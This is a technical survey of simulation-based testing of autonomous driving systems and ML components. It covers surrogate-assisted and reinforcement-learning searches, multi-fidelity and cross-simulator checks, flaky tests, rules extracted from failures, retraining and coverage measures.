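A surrogate model is a cheap model, fitted to earlier runs, that predicts a scenario's score without simulating it. A search with a surrogate usually goes through these steps:

1. Simulate an initial set of scenarios and record their scores.
2. Fit the surrogate to all the results so far.
3. Run an ordinary search, such as a genetic algorithm, on the surrogate. Predictions are so fast that it can go through hundreds of generations.
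4. Simulate the few candidates with the most dangerous predicted scores, and some whose predictions are very uncertain.
5. Go back to step 2 until the test budget runs out.

Nejati and colleagues classified 14 methods that use surrogates. In seven, the surrogate replaces the simulator during the search, and the simulator checks only the final candidates. Three use the surrogate to filter out poor candidates. The other four use several surrogates and run the simulator when their predictions differ widely.

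Ul Haq, Shin and Briand (2022) introduced SAMOTA in *Efficient Online Testing for DNN-Enabled Systems using Surrogate-Assisted and Many-Objective Optimization*. SAMOTA combines several surrogates with the many-objective search of MOSA and FITEST. They used it to test Pylot, a driving system with several neural networks, in the CARLA simulator. The search varied the road, weather, time of day and traffic to find violations of six requirements, such as avoiding pedestrians and obeying traffic lights. Each simulation took 5 to 10 minutes, so the two-hour budget allowed very few.

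SAMOTA alternates between a global and a local search. For the global search, it fits three types of model to all earlier runs, separately for each requirement that no run has violated yet. It averages the three predictions, giving more weight to models with smaller errors on the earlier runs, and measures uncertainty as the largest gap between any two models' predictions. As an invented example, suppose the models predict 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5 and have errors of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. SAMOTA's formula gives them weights of 5/12, 4/12 and 3/12, so the combined prediction is 0.525 and the uncertainty is 0.3. For each requirement, SAMOTA then simulates the candidate with the most dangerous prediction and the one with the greatest uncertainty.

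The local search takes the 20% of runs that came closest to violating a requirement and groups similar ones into clusters. It fits a separate model to each cluster and simulates the best candidate found with each model. A single model for all of these runs did significantly worse, because the runs can lie far apart in the search space.

Ul Haq and colleagues repeated each search 20 times. A randomly chosen SAMOTA run found violations of more requirements than a randomly chosen MOSA run about 75% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 74% against FITEST and 81% against random search. In two hours, SAMOTA went through more than 800 generations, nearly all of them on surrogates, while MOSA and FITEST completed about five. MOSA and FITEST did not significantly outperform random search. Ul Haq and colleagues expect the gap to shrink if MOSA and FITEST get much more time.

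For the first 40 minutes, SAMOTA was slower than MOSA because its surrogates had few runs to learn from. A version that started with a database of earlier runs led from the beginning, but its advantage over the ordinary version had disappeared after 80 minutes. In the experiments on local search, such a database held 587 scenarios, which would take two to four days to simulate. Existing results are worth reusing, but a two-hour search doesn't justify collecting that many.

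### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation chooses every new run with an explicit estimate of uncertainty. Its surrogate is usually a Gaussian process, also known as Kriging, which is one of SAMOTA's three model types. For any scenario *x*, it gives a predicted score μ(*x*) and a standard deviation σ(*x*), which is small near scenarios that have already run and grows with distance from them. If low scores mean danger, a common rule is to simulate the scenario with the lowest value of

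μ(*x*) − κσ(*x*),

where κ sets how much the uncertainty counts.

In an invented example, the score is the smallest gap between a car and a pedestrian. Scenario A resembles earlier runs and has a predicted gap of 0.8 metres with a standard deviation of 0.1. Scenario B lies in an unexplored area and has a predicted gap of 1.5 metres with a standard deviation of 0.6. With κ = 2, subtracting two standard deviations gives 0.6 for A and 0.3 for B, so the search simulates B. With κ = 0, it would simulate A and might never leave the area it has already explored.

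Bayesian optimisation makes good use of each simulation run but doesn't reduce the computation a run needs. *Optimizing Falsification for Learning-Based Control Systems* (2024) describes the computational demands of full-fidelity simulation as a significant drawback of the method, and proposes combining results from simulators of different fidelity.

### Using a cheaper simulator for some of the runs

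A low-fidelity simulator typically gives the driving system the exact positions of other road users instead of camera images or laser data, and computes the cars' motion with simplified equations. The simplest way to use one is to screen scenarios in it and confirm the failures in a high-fidelity simulator, but this misses any failure that occurs only in the high-fidelity simulator.

SimFusion, a tool from Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026), in *SimFusion*, decides for each scenario which simulator to use:

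1. Run a sample of scenarios in both simulators and record whether they agree on pass or fail.
2. Train a classifier to predict, from a scenario's parameters, the probability that the two will agree.
3. Let NSGA-II propose scenarios. If the predicted probability is above 0.8, use the low-fidelity simulator, and otherwise the high-fidelity one.
4. Use the scores from both simulators to breed the next generation.
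5. At the end, repeat the low-fidelity failures in the high-fidelity simulator and keep those that recur.

The classifier has an easier task than a surrogate because it doesn't have to predict how the car will behave. In a sample of 592 scenarios, the simulators agreed on 78.5% for one driving system, Autoware Mini, and on 62.3% for another, FrenetiX. Nearly all of this agreement was on passes, since both simulators reported a failure in only 1.7% of the scenarios. (Why simulators disagree is a matter for the next section.)

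The experiment compared SimFusion with searches that used only one simulator and with a surrogate method. The table gives the average number of confirmed failures over six searches. A clustering algorithm grouped the failures in the combined results into kinds, and the percentages show what share of those kinds each method reached.

| Method | Emergency braking for a pedestrian (3 hours) | Another car cuts in (2.5 hours) | Highway lane change (6 hours) |
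|---|---|---|---|
| Low fidelity only | 17 (23%) | 0 (0%) | 6 (22%) |
| High fidelity only | 76 (60%) | 129 (83%) | 16 (77%) |
| Surrogate | 164 (11%) | 88 (17%) | 37 (55%) |
| SimFusion | 247 (94%) | 177 (100%) | 44 (88%) |

SimFusion did best throughout, but faster runs don't explain all of its lead. In the cut-in scenario, it ran slightly fewer tests than the high-fidelity search (305 against 320), but 58% of its tests failed, compared with 40% for the high-fidelity search.

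The classifier also explains only part of the lead. SimFusion's advantage over a version that chose the simulator at random was 17% for Autoware Mini and 22% for FrenetiX. This implies that the random version found about 36 failures in the highway scenario, more than twice as many as the high-fidelity simulator alone. Most of the gain there seems to come simply from mixing the simulators, perhaps because the low-fidelity scores push the search towards scenarios it would otherwise neglect.

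Collecting the training data for Autoware Mini took 7.4 hours. Including this time, spread over six searches for emergency-braking failures, raises SimFusion's time per failure from 44 to 62 seconds, still well below the 142 seconds of the high-fidelity search. If a tester ran only one search, SimFusion would take about 152 seconds per failure, longer than the high-fidelity search.

### Failures that a cheap model hides

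Like a coarse grid, a surrogate can miss a failure region that lies between the simulated scenarios. If the valet-parking car stays about 1.5 metres from the pedestrian whenever the pedestrian sets off on a whole second, a smooth curve through these results also predicts 1.5 metres for a start at 3.5 seconds, even if the car would hit the pedestrian then. A Gaussian process may also give this prediction little uncertainty, because the results are so alike. Only another simulation in or near the failure region would reveal it, however long the search on the surrogate runs.

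Checking predicted failures in the simulator catches false alarms but not missed failures. *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (Shrinah, Bennett and Eder, 2026) describes ARIsTEO, a tool that refines its surrogate whenever a predicted failure turns out to be spurious. A scenario wrongly predicted to pass is never simulated unless the method also simulates uncertain or randomly chosen candidates.

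In the SimFusion comparison, the surrogate method skips a simulation if the predicted score, plus or minus the model's average error, lies entirely on the passing or the failing side. In the emergency-braking scenario, this method found more than twice as many failures as the high-fidelity search, but it found only 11% of the kinds of failure, while the high-fidelity search found 60%. In the cut-in scenario, it found fewer failures than the high-fidelity search, even though it evaluated 825 candidates on average and the high-fidelity search evaluated 320. This is probably because the surrogate was accurate in a few areas and wrong by more than its average error in others, although the experiment did not check the skipped scenarios directly.

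To check SimFusion, Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of scenarios that had passed in the low-fidelity simulator and reran them in the high-fidelity one. In the emergency-braking scenario 20% of them failed, and in the highway scenario 16% did. A low-fidelity pass is therefore weak evidence of safety, even when the classifier predicts that the simulators will agree.

Outdated training data can also make a surrogate inaccurate. Agents that learn by trial and error leave a log of their training episodes, and several methods fit surrogates to this log because it requires no extra simulations. But an agent may improve after an episode is logged. *DreamTest* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) took a log of 5,099 parking episodes with 132 failures and reran most of them with the finished agent. In the reruns, 71 failures became passes and 20 passes became failures, so more than half of the logged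 failures were out of date.

The paper's own surrogate, DreamTest, makes fuller use of the log. It learns what the agent does at each step of an episode and what happens next. For a new scenario, it generates several imagined episodes and averages their predicted chances of failure. With the same number of simulator runs to check the candidates, the best searches with DreamTest found 29% more new failures than the best rival combination in a parking task, 22% more for a simulated humanoid robot and 79% more in a driving task.

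A surrogate may also fail on a task that differs from the one it learned. Shrinah and colleagues trained a network on 2,716 simulated drone flights along one route to predict how close the drone would come to two obstacles. For a new route, software shifts and rotates the obstacles to match the original route. Of the tests selected using the network, 42% brought the drone within 1.5 metres of an obstacle, compared with about 10% of randomly generated tests. However, the predictions transferred poorly to routes with different flight-path characteristics.

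The training flights also count toward the number of simulations. If a tester collected them just to test one new route, random generation with the same total number of flights would find more close approaches until the network had selected about 850 tests. Shrinah and colleagues have published the trained network and its data, so others testing similar routes don't have to repeat the training flights.

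### Choosing disturbances during the run

The methods above fix a scenario before the run starts, which becomes impractical when the traffic, fog and light can change at every time step. Even ten choices at each of 2,500 steps give 10²⁵⁰⁰ possible sequences. A search can instead observe the run and choose one disturbance at a time.

Ritchie Lee and colleagues introduced adaptive stress testing in 2015 for aircraft collision avoidance systems, and Mark Koren and colleagues later extended it to cars. The method searches for the most likely sequence of disturbances that ends in a failure. At each step, it chooses a disturbance, such as a change in a pedestrian's speed or noise in a sensor. Its reward adds the logarithms of the disturbances' probabilities to a score for the outcome. If a sudden change of direction has a probability of 1%, a collision that needs one such change loses 4.6 points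 and a collision that needs three loses 13.8. The search therefore favors the first collision, but its estimates of likelihood are only as accurate as the probabilities the tester supplies.

Reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error, can find out which disturbances work. In Q-learning, a table holds an estimate *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the total future reward for taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step, the algorithm updates the estimate:

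*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)].

Here *r* is the reward just received, *s*′ is the new state, and the maximum is over the actions *a*′ available in *s*′. The learning rate α sets the size of the update, and γ sets the weight of later rewards.

Ul Haq, Shin and Briand (2022), in *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems*, extended this to several requirements. Their method, MORLOT, keeps one table for each requirement and repeats these steps during a run:

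1. Record the state of the tested car, the car in front, a pedestrian, the weather, the fog and the light.
2. Find the requirement with the highest reward at the previous step, among those that no run has violated yet.
3. Take the best action in that requirement's table, or sometimes a random one.
4. Apply the action, compute a reward for every requirement and update all the tables.

Like MOSA, MORLOT archives violations. The actions are small, such as changing the front car's throttle by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. For most requirements, the reward is 1/*d*, where *d* is a distance scaled between 0 and 1. If *d* is 0.2 for the car in front and 0.5 for the pedestrian, the rewards are 5 and 2, so MORLOT next uses the table for collisions with vehicles.

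Ul Haq and colleagues tested Transfuser, a learned driving system, on three roads, running each method ten times per road for four hours each time. MORLOT violated significantly more requirements than MOSA, FITEST and random search. Only MORLOT made the car hit another vehicle, which it did in all ten searches on the straight road, all ten on the left turn and two on the right turn. MOSA and FITEST, which had to choose up to 2,500 steps in advance, did no better than random search. A later replication did not reproduce MORLOT's advantage (see the section on comparing search with simpler methods).

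The published reward formula also seems to hinder the search for violations of one requirement, that the car should reach its destination in time. It gives a higher reward the closer the car gets to the destination, which steers the search away from late arrivals. This may be why random search found late arrivals in 14 of 20 searches on the straight road and the left turn, and MORLOT in only six.

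MORLOT treats the requirements as independent, but a tester may want to violate several at once, for example to find a scenario in which the car both crashes and fails to complete its route. *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways of doing this on six roads. One averages the rewards into a single number, and the other keeps them separate and varies their weights during training. The two were about equally effective in many cases. Separate rewards tended to produce more failing scenarios and more varied ones, while the single reward led to more severe violations.

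### Language models that propose scenarios

A language model can also write whole scenarios and revise them based on the results. In Teach-to-Crash, the method by Ghazal and colleagues, a small model (GPT-5 nano) writes ten scenarios at a time. Each scenario gives two other cars new target speeds and new positions, chosen from eight around the tested car, every ten seconds for up to a minute. The prompt includes the ten latest results. If the collision rate or the average time to collision stops improving before it reaches a target, a stronger model (GPT-5 mini) writes a line of guidance for the next batch, such as having one car cut in while the other blocks the way out.

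Ghazal and colleagues compared Teach-to-Crash with two baselines in CARLA. PAFOT is a genetic algorithm that uses the same grid of positions, and ChatScene uses a language model to turn descriptions into scenarios but doesn't learn from the results. On average, 91% of Teach-to-Crash's scenarios ended in a collision, compared with 79% for PAFOT and 64% for ChatScene. PAFOT found 179 collisions per simulated hour and Teach-to-Crash found 136, but PAFOT's results varied much more from run to run. The comparison leaves out the time and cost of running the language models, so it can't show whether Teach-to-Crash makes testing cheaper.

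It is also unclear how much the stronger model helps. In the first of two set-ups, scenarios written under its guidance made up 78% of all scenarios and produced 77% of the collisions. They caused collisions slightly less often than unguided ones (91% against 93%). This comparison may understate the stronger model's benefit, because that model is used only when the search has stalled. A fairer test would run the small model alone for the whole budget.

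About 90% of Teach-to-Crash's scenarios produced a new collision pattern, against 52% for PAFOT, but a pattern counts as new if a single position or speed band differs at any step. With about 10²¹ possible patterns, almost any two random scenarios would differ, so the gap is stronger evidence that PAFOT repeats itself than that Teach-to-Crash explores unusually well. The study did not include random scenarios on the same grid, which would have been a useful baseline because collisions were so common. The main comparison tested CARLA's built-in autopilot, which is not a learned component.

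## Confirming failures and finding their conditions

A search ends with a list of runs that the test oracle marked as failures. Some of these were not caused by the system under test. The image may be unreadable, the simulator may have a bug, or another car may have left no time to brake. A search collects more of these false failures than random testing does, because it keeps the worst-scoring scenarios and generates new ones from them, regardless of what caused the bad scores.

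Something similar happened with IEE's facial key-point network. The search looked for images in which the network's prediction was far from the labelled position of a point, but either a wrong prediction or a wrong label can produce that distance. According to *Automatic Test Suite Generation for Key-Points Detection DNNs using Many-Objective Search*, inspecting the results showed that the simulator's labels were inaccurate because the texture of the face had shifted relative to the 3D mesh that defines the points.

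A search also selects scenarios that failed by chance. Suppose random variation in a simulator gives each of 1,000 scenarios a 2% chance of a collision in each run. About 20 will collide, and the search will generate new scenarios from those 20, although they are no more dangerous than the other 980. If a tester reran each of the 20 once, probably none would collide.

### Inputs that nobody could recognise

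Checking whether an input is valid before rerunning it avoids wasting time on impossible scenarios. Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, call an input valid if a human expert can confidently give it a label from the component's domain. An ordinary program can reject bad input, but a network that classifies animals will name an animal even when the picture shows a car. A valid input doesn't have to be realistic, since an edited photograph of a dog can look unreal and still clearly show a dog.

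Riccio and Tonella tested five generators on three image classification tasks, with 220 human assessors and two automatic validators. The automatic validators accepted 84% of the generated inputs, but the generators did not always preserve the label. Generators usually start from an image with a known label and assume that small changes won't alter it, so even a valid input can have the wrong label. If a search bends the strokes of a 5 until it looks like a 6, and the classifier labels it 6, the test records a failure although the classifier is right.

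Both validators use a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a few numbers and then rebuilds it. The network learns from the same data as the classifier, so it rebuilds familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. Each validator rejects images that the network rebuilds too poorly. SelfOracle sets its threshold by fitting a probability distribution to the rebuilding errors on the training images, and the tester chooses what share of good images to reject, such as 1%. DAIV sets its threshold using images from outside the domain, such as cars for an animal classifier.

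The validators agreed with the human assessors 78% of the time, so an automatic filter would discard a usable failure or keep a useless one for more than one input in five. The validators had trouble with detailed images and with simple images that people could read but that differed from the training data. The second weakness is a problem because a search for hard cases should find unfamiliar but readable inputs. A person should therefore look at some of the rejected inputs as well as the accepted ones.

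### Runs that disagree

The next check is to rerun the failing scenario unchanged. Testers call a test flaky if its result varies between identical runs. In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, Osikowicz, Shin and McMinn (2025) ran a learned driving system, TransFuser++, ten times in each of 128 CARLA scenarios. In 40 scenarios (31%), the number of violations of at least one safety requirement varied between runs. In one scenario, the car met another car at a four-way stop. It crossed safely in some runs, but in others it collided or the two cars blocked each other. The researchers had ruled out randomness in the driving system, and they suspect that tiny differences in the vehicles' positions grew into different outcomes.

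The share of scenarios that switched between pass and fail may be lower than 31%, since a scenario with one collision in some runs and two in others also counts as unstable. The least stable scenario resulted from a simulator bug. The car drove through a street barrier in every run, but CARLA recorded anywhere from zero to five collisions, so a search that rewarded collisions would have kept the run with five.

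Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin's follow-up, *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, used a newer version of CARLA and found 96 of 220 shorter scenarios (44%) unstable. The scenarios were different, so this doesn't show that CARLA got worse. In 217 of the 220, repeated runs diverged within the first three observations, which suggests that the cause is how CARLA sets up a scenario. MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, had no unstable scenarios out of 200 in the first study and three out of 1,000 in the second. But MetaDrive has no pedestrians and a different agent drove the car, so the simulator may not explain the whole difference.

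Collisions with other vehicles, which many searches look for, were among the least stable results in CARLA. Over ten runs of an unstable scenario, the number of vehicle collisions had an average standard deviation of 0.32, compared with 0.01 for pedestrian collisions. The low figure for pedestrians may only reflect how rare those collisions were, since the count of a rare event also has a standard deviation near zero.

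Instability varies widely between set-ups. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1–5% of tests were flaky, depending on the definition of a failure, and excludes them from its dataset. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) reports a range of 4% to 68% on one of its measures. Reruns also changed the scores that guided the search and the number of failures it found. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) reports that variation in CARLA stayed within acceptable limits only when the system load was at most 75% and each run stopped at the first collision.

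One passing rerun is weak evidence that a scenario is safe, because a scenario that fails 30% of the time has a 70% chance of passing. With ten reruns, the chance of seeing no failure drops to 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, but for a scenario that fails 10% of the time it is still 35%. The run that found the scenario should not count towards its failure rate, because the search selected the scenario for that bad result.

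Rerunning each failure ten times can be slow. CARLA scenarios averaged about 13 minutes each in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025), and at that rate, rerunning 100 failures ten times each would occupy one simulator for nine days. Amini and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise flaky tests from fewer runs. Osikowicz and colleagues suggest measuring flakiness before the campaign starts by running at least 30 random scenarios ten times each, which takes 25 hours at five minutes per run.

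A failure that recurs in three runs out of ten may still be worth fixing. No two encounters on the road are exactly alike, so a system that crashes in 30% of nearly identical encounters has a weakness, unless the simulator itself causes the crashes.

### Shrinking an unreliable failure

An intermittent failure is hard to debug, especially if it comes at the end of a long run. Delta debugging shortens a failing test automatically. It splits the test into parts, runs each part and each remainder, and keeps any shorter version that still fails. If none does, it splits the test more finely. It stops when removing any single element would make the failure disappear. The original method runs each version only once, so with a flaky test it can reject a shorter version that can still fail because that version happened to pass.

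In *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions*, Valle, Ali and Arrieta (2026) repeat the runs and compare the results statistically. Because this is slow, they also present two faster variants that shorten the test speculatively, repeat runs only when necessary, and go back a step if the failure has been lost. They tried the methods on an industrial lift-dispatching system, a mobile robot controlled by a neural network, and a robot arm controlled by a model that takes in images and instructions. A lift test can cover a whole day and thousands of passengers, only a few of whom may matter to the failure.

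The shortened tests often reproduced the failure more reliably than the originals. Suppose a robot crashes only if five earlier events each go a certain way, and each does so 80% of the time. The full test then reaches the crash in 0.8⁵, or 33%, of runs. A shorter test that starts just before the crash doesn't depend on those five events.

### Trying a second simulator

A failure that occurs every time may still come from the simulator. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) tested the pedestrian detection system from the 2016 study by Ben Abdessalem and colleagues in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC. They used the same search in both and simplified the scene to a straight road with one pedestrian. Some differences remained, as the pedestrian was a man in one simulator and a woman in the other, with different clothes and a different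 way of running.

The search produced 400 scenarios in each simulator, all of them collisions or near misses. In more than half, the system also failed to detect the pedestrian, which counted as a safety violation. Borg and colleagues then ran each scenario in the other simulator:

| Result in the other simulator | Violations found in PreScan | Violations found in Pro-SiVIC |
|---|---|---|
| Still a violation | 78 (34%) | 212 (90%) |
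| Still a collision or near miss, but the system detected the pedestrian | 45 | 0 |
| No longer a collision or near miss | 106 | 24 |
| Total | 229 | 236 |

A tester with only PreScan would have reported 229 violations, and about two thirds of them would not have occurred in Pro-SiVIC. Most of the disagreement came from how the car and pedestrian moved, since in the largest group of violations that did not recur, the scenario was no longer dangerous in Pro-SiVIC. Of the scores, the distance between the pedestrian and the warning area in front of the car was the most consistent across the simulators, and time to collision was the least consistent.

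Later methods build the comparison into the testing. *Two is Better Than One* describes "digital siblings", two simulators in which the same lane-keeping network drives. The method runs a separate search in each simulator, repeats every test in the other, and reports a failure only where the two agree. Together, the siblings predicted failures in a third, more specialised simulation better than either did alone. That simulation modelled a real 1:16-scale car, so the result is only indirect evidence about real roads.

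A weakness of this method is that each search still uses its budget to generate new scenarios from failures that don't occur in the other simulator. MultiSim, described in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, runs every candidate road in both simulators during the search. It favours roads on which the car drives badly in both and gets similar scores. The study counted a failure as valid if it occurred in all three simulators used. On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 65% for digital siblings and 47% for a search in one simulator. MultiSim can also learn to predict which scenarios will give different results in the two simulators and skip them, whereas SimFusion uses similar predictions to decide when a simulator that needs less computation is sufficient.

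Agreement between simulators makes a failure more credible, but disagreement doesn't show which simulator is wrong. Borg and colleagues note that PreScan focuses on vehicle physics and Pro-SiVIC on accurate sensors. If a sensor effect that only Pro-SiVIC models makes the detector miss a pedestrian, PreScan will never reproduce the failure. A method that keeps only failures found in both simulators would discard it, although it could well happen on the road. Serious failures that appear in only one simulator are therefore worth examining more closely, or testing with real equipment where this is safe.

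### Collisions that the other car forced

A confirmed collision may still have been impossible to avoid. Earlier sections described tests that filter out such collisions after a search has found them. *Dynasto* (Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues, 2026) instead makes validity part of the search's score. It tests learned controllers that drive on a two-lane highway with one other car, in a simple two-dimensional simulator.

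The other car must leave a safe distance when it cuts in or brakes. If both cars can brake at 5 m/s², the safe distance in metres is

(*v*² − *u*²)/10 + 0.2*v* + 5,

where *v* is the speed of the car behind and *u* the speed of the car in front, in metres per second. The first term covers the difference in braking distance, the second allows 0.2 seconds to react, and the last is a fixed margin. If the tested car is behind at 25 m/s and the other car cuts in at 20 m/s, the safe distance is 22.5 + 5 + 5 = 32.5 metres. Software checks each collision against three rules. The collision is invalid if the other car cut in too close, braked too close, or accelerated into the tested car from behind.

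Dynasto works in two steps:

1. The other car learns by trial and error to cause collisions. It gets a reward of 30 for a valid collision and a penalty for an invalid one, which grows with the shortfall from the safe distance.
2. A genetic algorithm varies the starting positions, speeds, headings and lanes, while the other car repeats actions that led to valid collisions in the first step.

With the same total budget, Dynasto found 60–70% more valid failures than the first step alone. Humeniuk and colleagues then described each failure as a sequence of events, such as "cuts in, brakes, brakes, collision", and grouped similar sequences. About 200 failures for each controller fell into about 12 patterns, which are far easier for a developer to review. In many of them, the tested car changed lanes without enough room or failed to brake for a slower car.

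The number of failures that count as valid depends on the assumed reaction time. When both cars travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h), the formula gives a safe distance of 10 metres. With the 1.15 seconds that Tran and colleagues' careful human driver needs before braking, it would give about 34 metres. Some of Dynasto's valid failures are therefore collisions that a careful person could not have avoided. This is reasonable if the controller should react faster than people, but developers have to decide that before counting failures.

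### When a component's error becomes a hazard

Failures found by testing only the component need a further check, because the rest of the car may cope with the error, for example when glare hides a vehicle for a single frame. In *Identifying the Hazard Boundary of ML-enabled Autonomous Systems Using Cooperative Co-Evolutionary Search*, Sharifi, Shin and colleagues (2023) look for dangerous combinations of component errors and driving situations.

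Suppose a car drives at 10 m/s, needs 10 metres to stop, and receives 20 camera images per second. If a pedestrian stands 15 metres ahead, the car has 5 metres to spare, so the detector can miss the pedestrian in ten images before a collision becomes unavoidable. At 30 metres, it can miss 40. Fifteen missed images therefore cause a collision at 15 metres but not at 30. The hazard boundary separates the cases that lead to a collision from those that don't.

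MLCSHE, the method of Sharifi and colleagues, searches for this boundary with two populations, one of scenarios and one of component behaviours, such as a sequence of missed detections. Neither a scenario nor a behaviour can run alone, so MLCSHE runs each one with several members of the other population and uses the results to score it. This approach, called cooperative co-evolution, splits one very large search into two smaller ones.

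The boundary is blurred because the same combination can be safe in one run and unsafe in another. MLCSHE therefore estimates the probability of a safe result in the region around each combination and looks for places where that probability is close to a chosen threshold. In tests of the driving system Pylot in CARLA, it found significantly more distinct boundary regions than an ordinary genetic algorithm or random search. Developers could use the boundary to build a monitor that slows or stops the car when the detector's errors become dangerous. They could also use it to rank component failures and start by repairing those well inside the hazardous region.

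### Turning failures into readable conditions

A list of failures is more useful if a developer knows what the failures have in common. A decision tree can show this by repeatedly splitting the runs on simple conditions, such as whether the car was faster than 20 m/s, so that each final group contains mostly passes or mostly failures. A regression tree does the same for a numerical score. In both kinds of tree, the conditions on the path to a group form a rule describing the runs in it.

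Ul Haq and colleagues fitted one regression tree for each of the 27 key points on IEE's faces, using 3,854 images from ten hours of searching. On average, the trees' predictions of the network's error were off by 0.01, measured as a share of the face's size. These are four of the rules for a point on the mouth, all for the same face model:

| Pitch of head (degrees) | Roll (degrees) | Yaw (degrees) | Average error |
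|---|---|---|---|
| below 18.41 | any | any | 0.04 |
| 18.41 or more | below −22.31 | below 17.06 | 0.26 |
| 18.41 or more | below −22.31 | 17.06 to under 19 | 0.71 |
| 18.41 or more | below −22.31 | 19 or more | 0.36 |

By IEE's limit of 0.05, the network is acceptable on average in the first row and useless in the third. The rule doesn't give the cause, so Ul Haq and colleagues took an image that matched the third row and moved only the light source. This confirmed that a shadow had caused the large error. The search had kept the light fixed, so the tree could describe the shadow only through the head angles that produced it. With the light elsewhere, those angles might be harmless, while others might cause large errors. A developer who relied on the rule alone might collect more pictures of tilted heads, when the gaze detector needs to recognise shadows and ignore the points inside them.

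Rules also reflect the faults of the simulator. Borg and colleagues fitted a decision tree to the results from each of two simulators. In PreScan, most violations occurred when the car was faster than about 68 km/h. In Pro-SiVIC, the main conditions were the pedestrian's direction and a walking speed of at least 1.17 m/s. The two sets of results clearly agreed only that every scenario with the car at 72 km/h or more was a violation.

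Another problem is that the tree learns from scenarios the search chose. If the search mostly tried fast cars, the tree has little evidence about slow ones. The failure rate in a group may also differ from the rate among all scenarios that fit the group's rule. A tester can check the rule by drawing new random scenarios inside and outside its conditions and comparing how often they fail.

### Retraining on the failures

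Developers can add confirmed failures to the training data. Rules help because the simulator can generate any number of new images that meet the dangerous conditions they describe. Ul Haq and colleagues expected retraining on the generated tests to make IEE's network more accurate, but left measuring the gain to future work. IEE's own improvements to the network don't show how much new training data helps, because IEE changed the network's training data and structure together.

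It is easy to overstate how much a network gains from retraining on the failures a search finds. Suppose a search finds 500 images that a network gets wrong, and after retraining on them the network gets 450 right. The old network scored zero only because the search picked images it got wrong. A network retrained on the original data from a different random start would probably get some of them right too. The new network has also seen these images and their labels, so its score on them reflects both real improvement and memorization.

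Keeping 100 of the 500 images out of the training provides only a limited test, because the search derives new images from old ones and many of those 100 will be near copies of images in the training set. The network could pass them all and still fail on a kind of image that the search never reached. The old failures remain useful for checking that a repaired fault hasn't returned, but they are no longer an independent test of the network. They also lose that independence if developers don't train on them but use them to choose between versions.

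For a fairer measurement, the tester can run several new searches on both the old and the new network, with the same budget and settings, and compare how many valid failures the searches find in each. Testing both networks on a random sample from the ODD shows whether ordinary performance improved or got worse. Training a third network with an equal number of random extra images also helps, because any additional data might have produced the same gain.

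Retraining makes the earlier checks more important. If IEE had trained on the images with misplaced labels, the network would have learned to put the key points in the wrong places, and its score would have improved on a test with the same faulty labels.

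## Measuring what the tests have covered

When a search stops finding new failures, it may have found them all, or it may have used its whole budget on one small part of the search space. Coverage, the share of a defined set of test targets that the tests have reached, helps to tell these cases apart. A coverage figure means little until the tester names the set, because the same 30 runs can cover 100% of one set and 0.003% of another.

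### What each measure counts

Take a logical scenario with ten parameters, each with four values. For a continuous parameter such as speed, the four values are intervals, called bins, and a run covers a bin if its speed falls inside it. A tester can then count single values, combinations of values from two or more parameters, or full combinations of all ten:

| Things to cover | Total | Covered by one run | Fewest runs that could cover them all |
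|---|---|---|---|
| Single values | 40 | 10 (25%) | 4 |
| Pairs of values | 720 | 45 (6.3%) | 16 |
| Triples of values | 7,680 | 120 (1.6%) | 64 |
| Full combinations | 1,048,576 | 1 (0.0001%) | 1,048,576 |

There are 45 ways to choose two of the ten parameters, and each choice has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, for 720 pairs in total. In general, *n* parameters with *k* values each have C(*n*, *t*) × *k*ᵗ combinations of *t* values, where C(*n*, *t*) is the number of ways to choose *t* parameters. The share of these combinations that appear in the tests is called *t*-way coverage.

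Covering every pair takes at least 16 runs, and a real test suite needs more. A suite of 30 runs that covers every pair covers at most 47% of the triples and 0.003% of the full combinations. Suppose the aircraft detector from the start of this report fails only when dusk, haze and dark terrain coincide, and each is one of four possible values. A random run has a 1 in 64 chance of combining them, so a 30-run suite that covers all pairs but includes triples more or less at random would have about a 38% chance of testing this combination.

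Coverage of a feature map, such as the one DeepHyperion fills, counts the cells that contain at least one test. It is harder to know how many cells to divide by, because some may be impossible to fill. If a search fills 30 cells out of 100 and 60 of the others are impossible to fill, it has covered 30% of the map but 75% of the cells that any test could reach. Full coverage is also easy to achieve when the groups are coarse. In *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) applied a related measure to a standard test set of 10,000 small photographs. The measure grouped similar inputs into 40 clusters, so 40 photographs, one from each cluster, were enough to cover them all.

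Neuron coverage counts neurons in the network rather than conditions outside it. A neuron is covered if the number it computes from its inputs exceeds a threshold in at least one test.

### Finding and filling gaps

A search can aim for coverage by scoring each run on how many new items it covers. In the example above, the first run covers 45 pairs. If the second run shares three values with the first, it repeats three pairs and adds 42. Scoring runs this way spreads them out but doesn't favour dangerous scenarios. A tester can also use the coverage report to fix part of the scenario and a failure score to choose the rest. If no run has combined night with an icy road, the tester fixes those two values and lets an ordinary search vary the other eight parameters.

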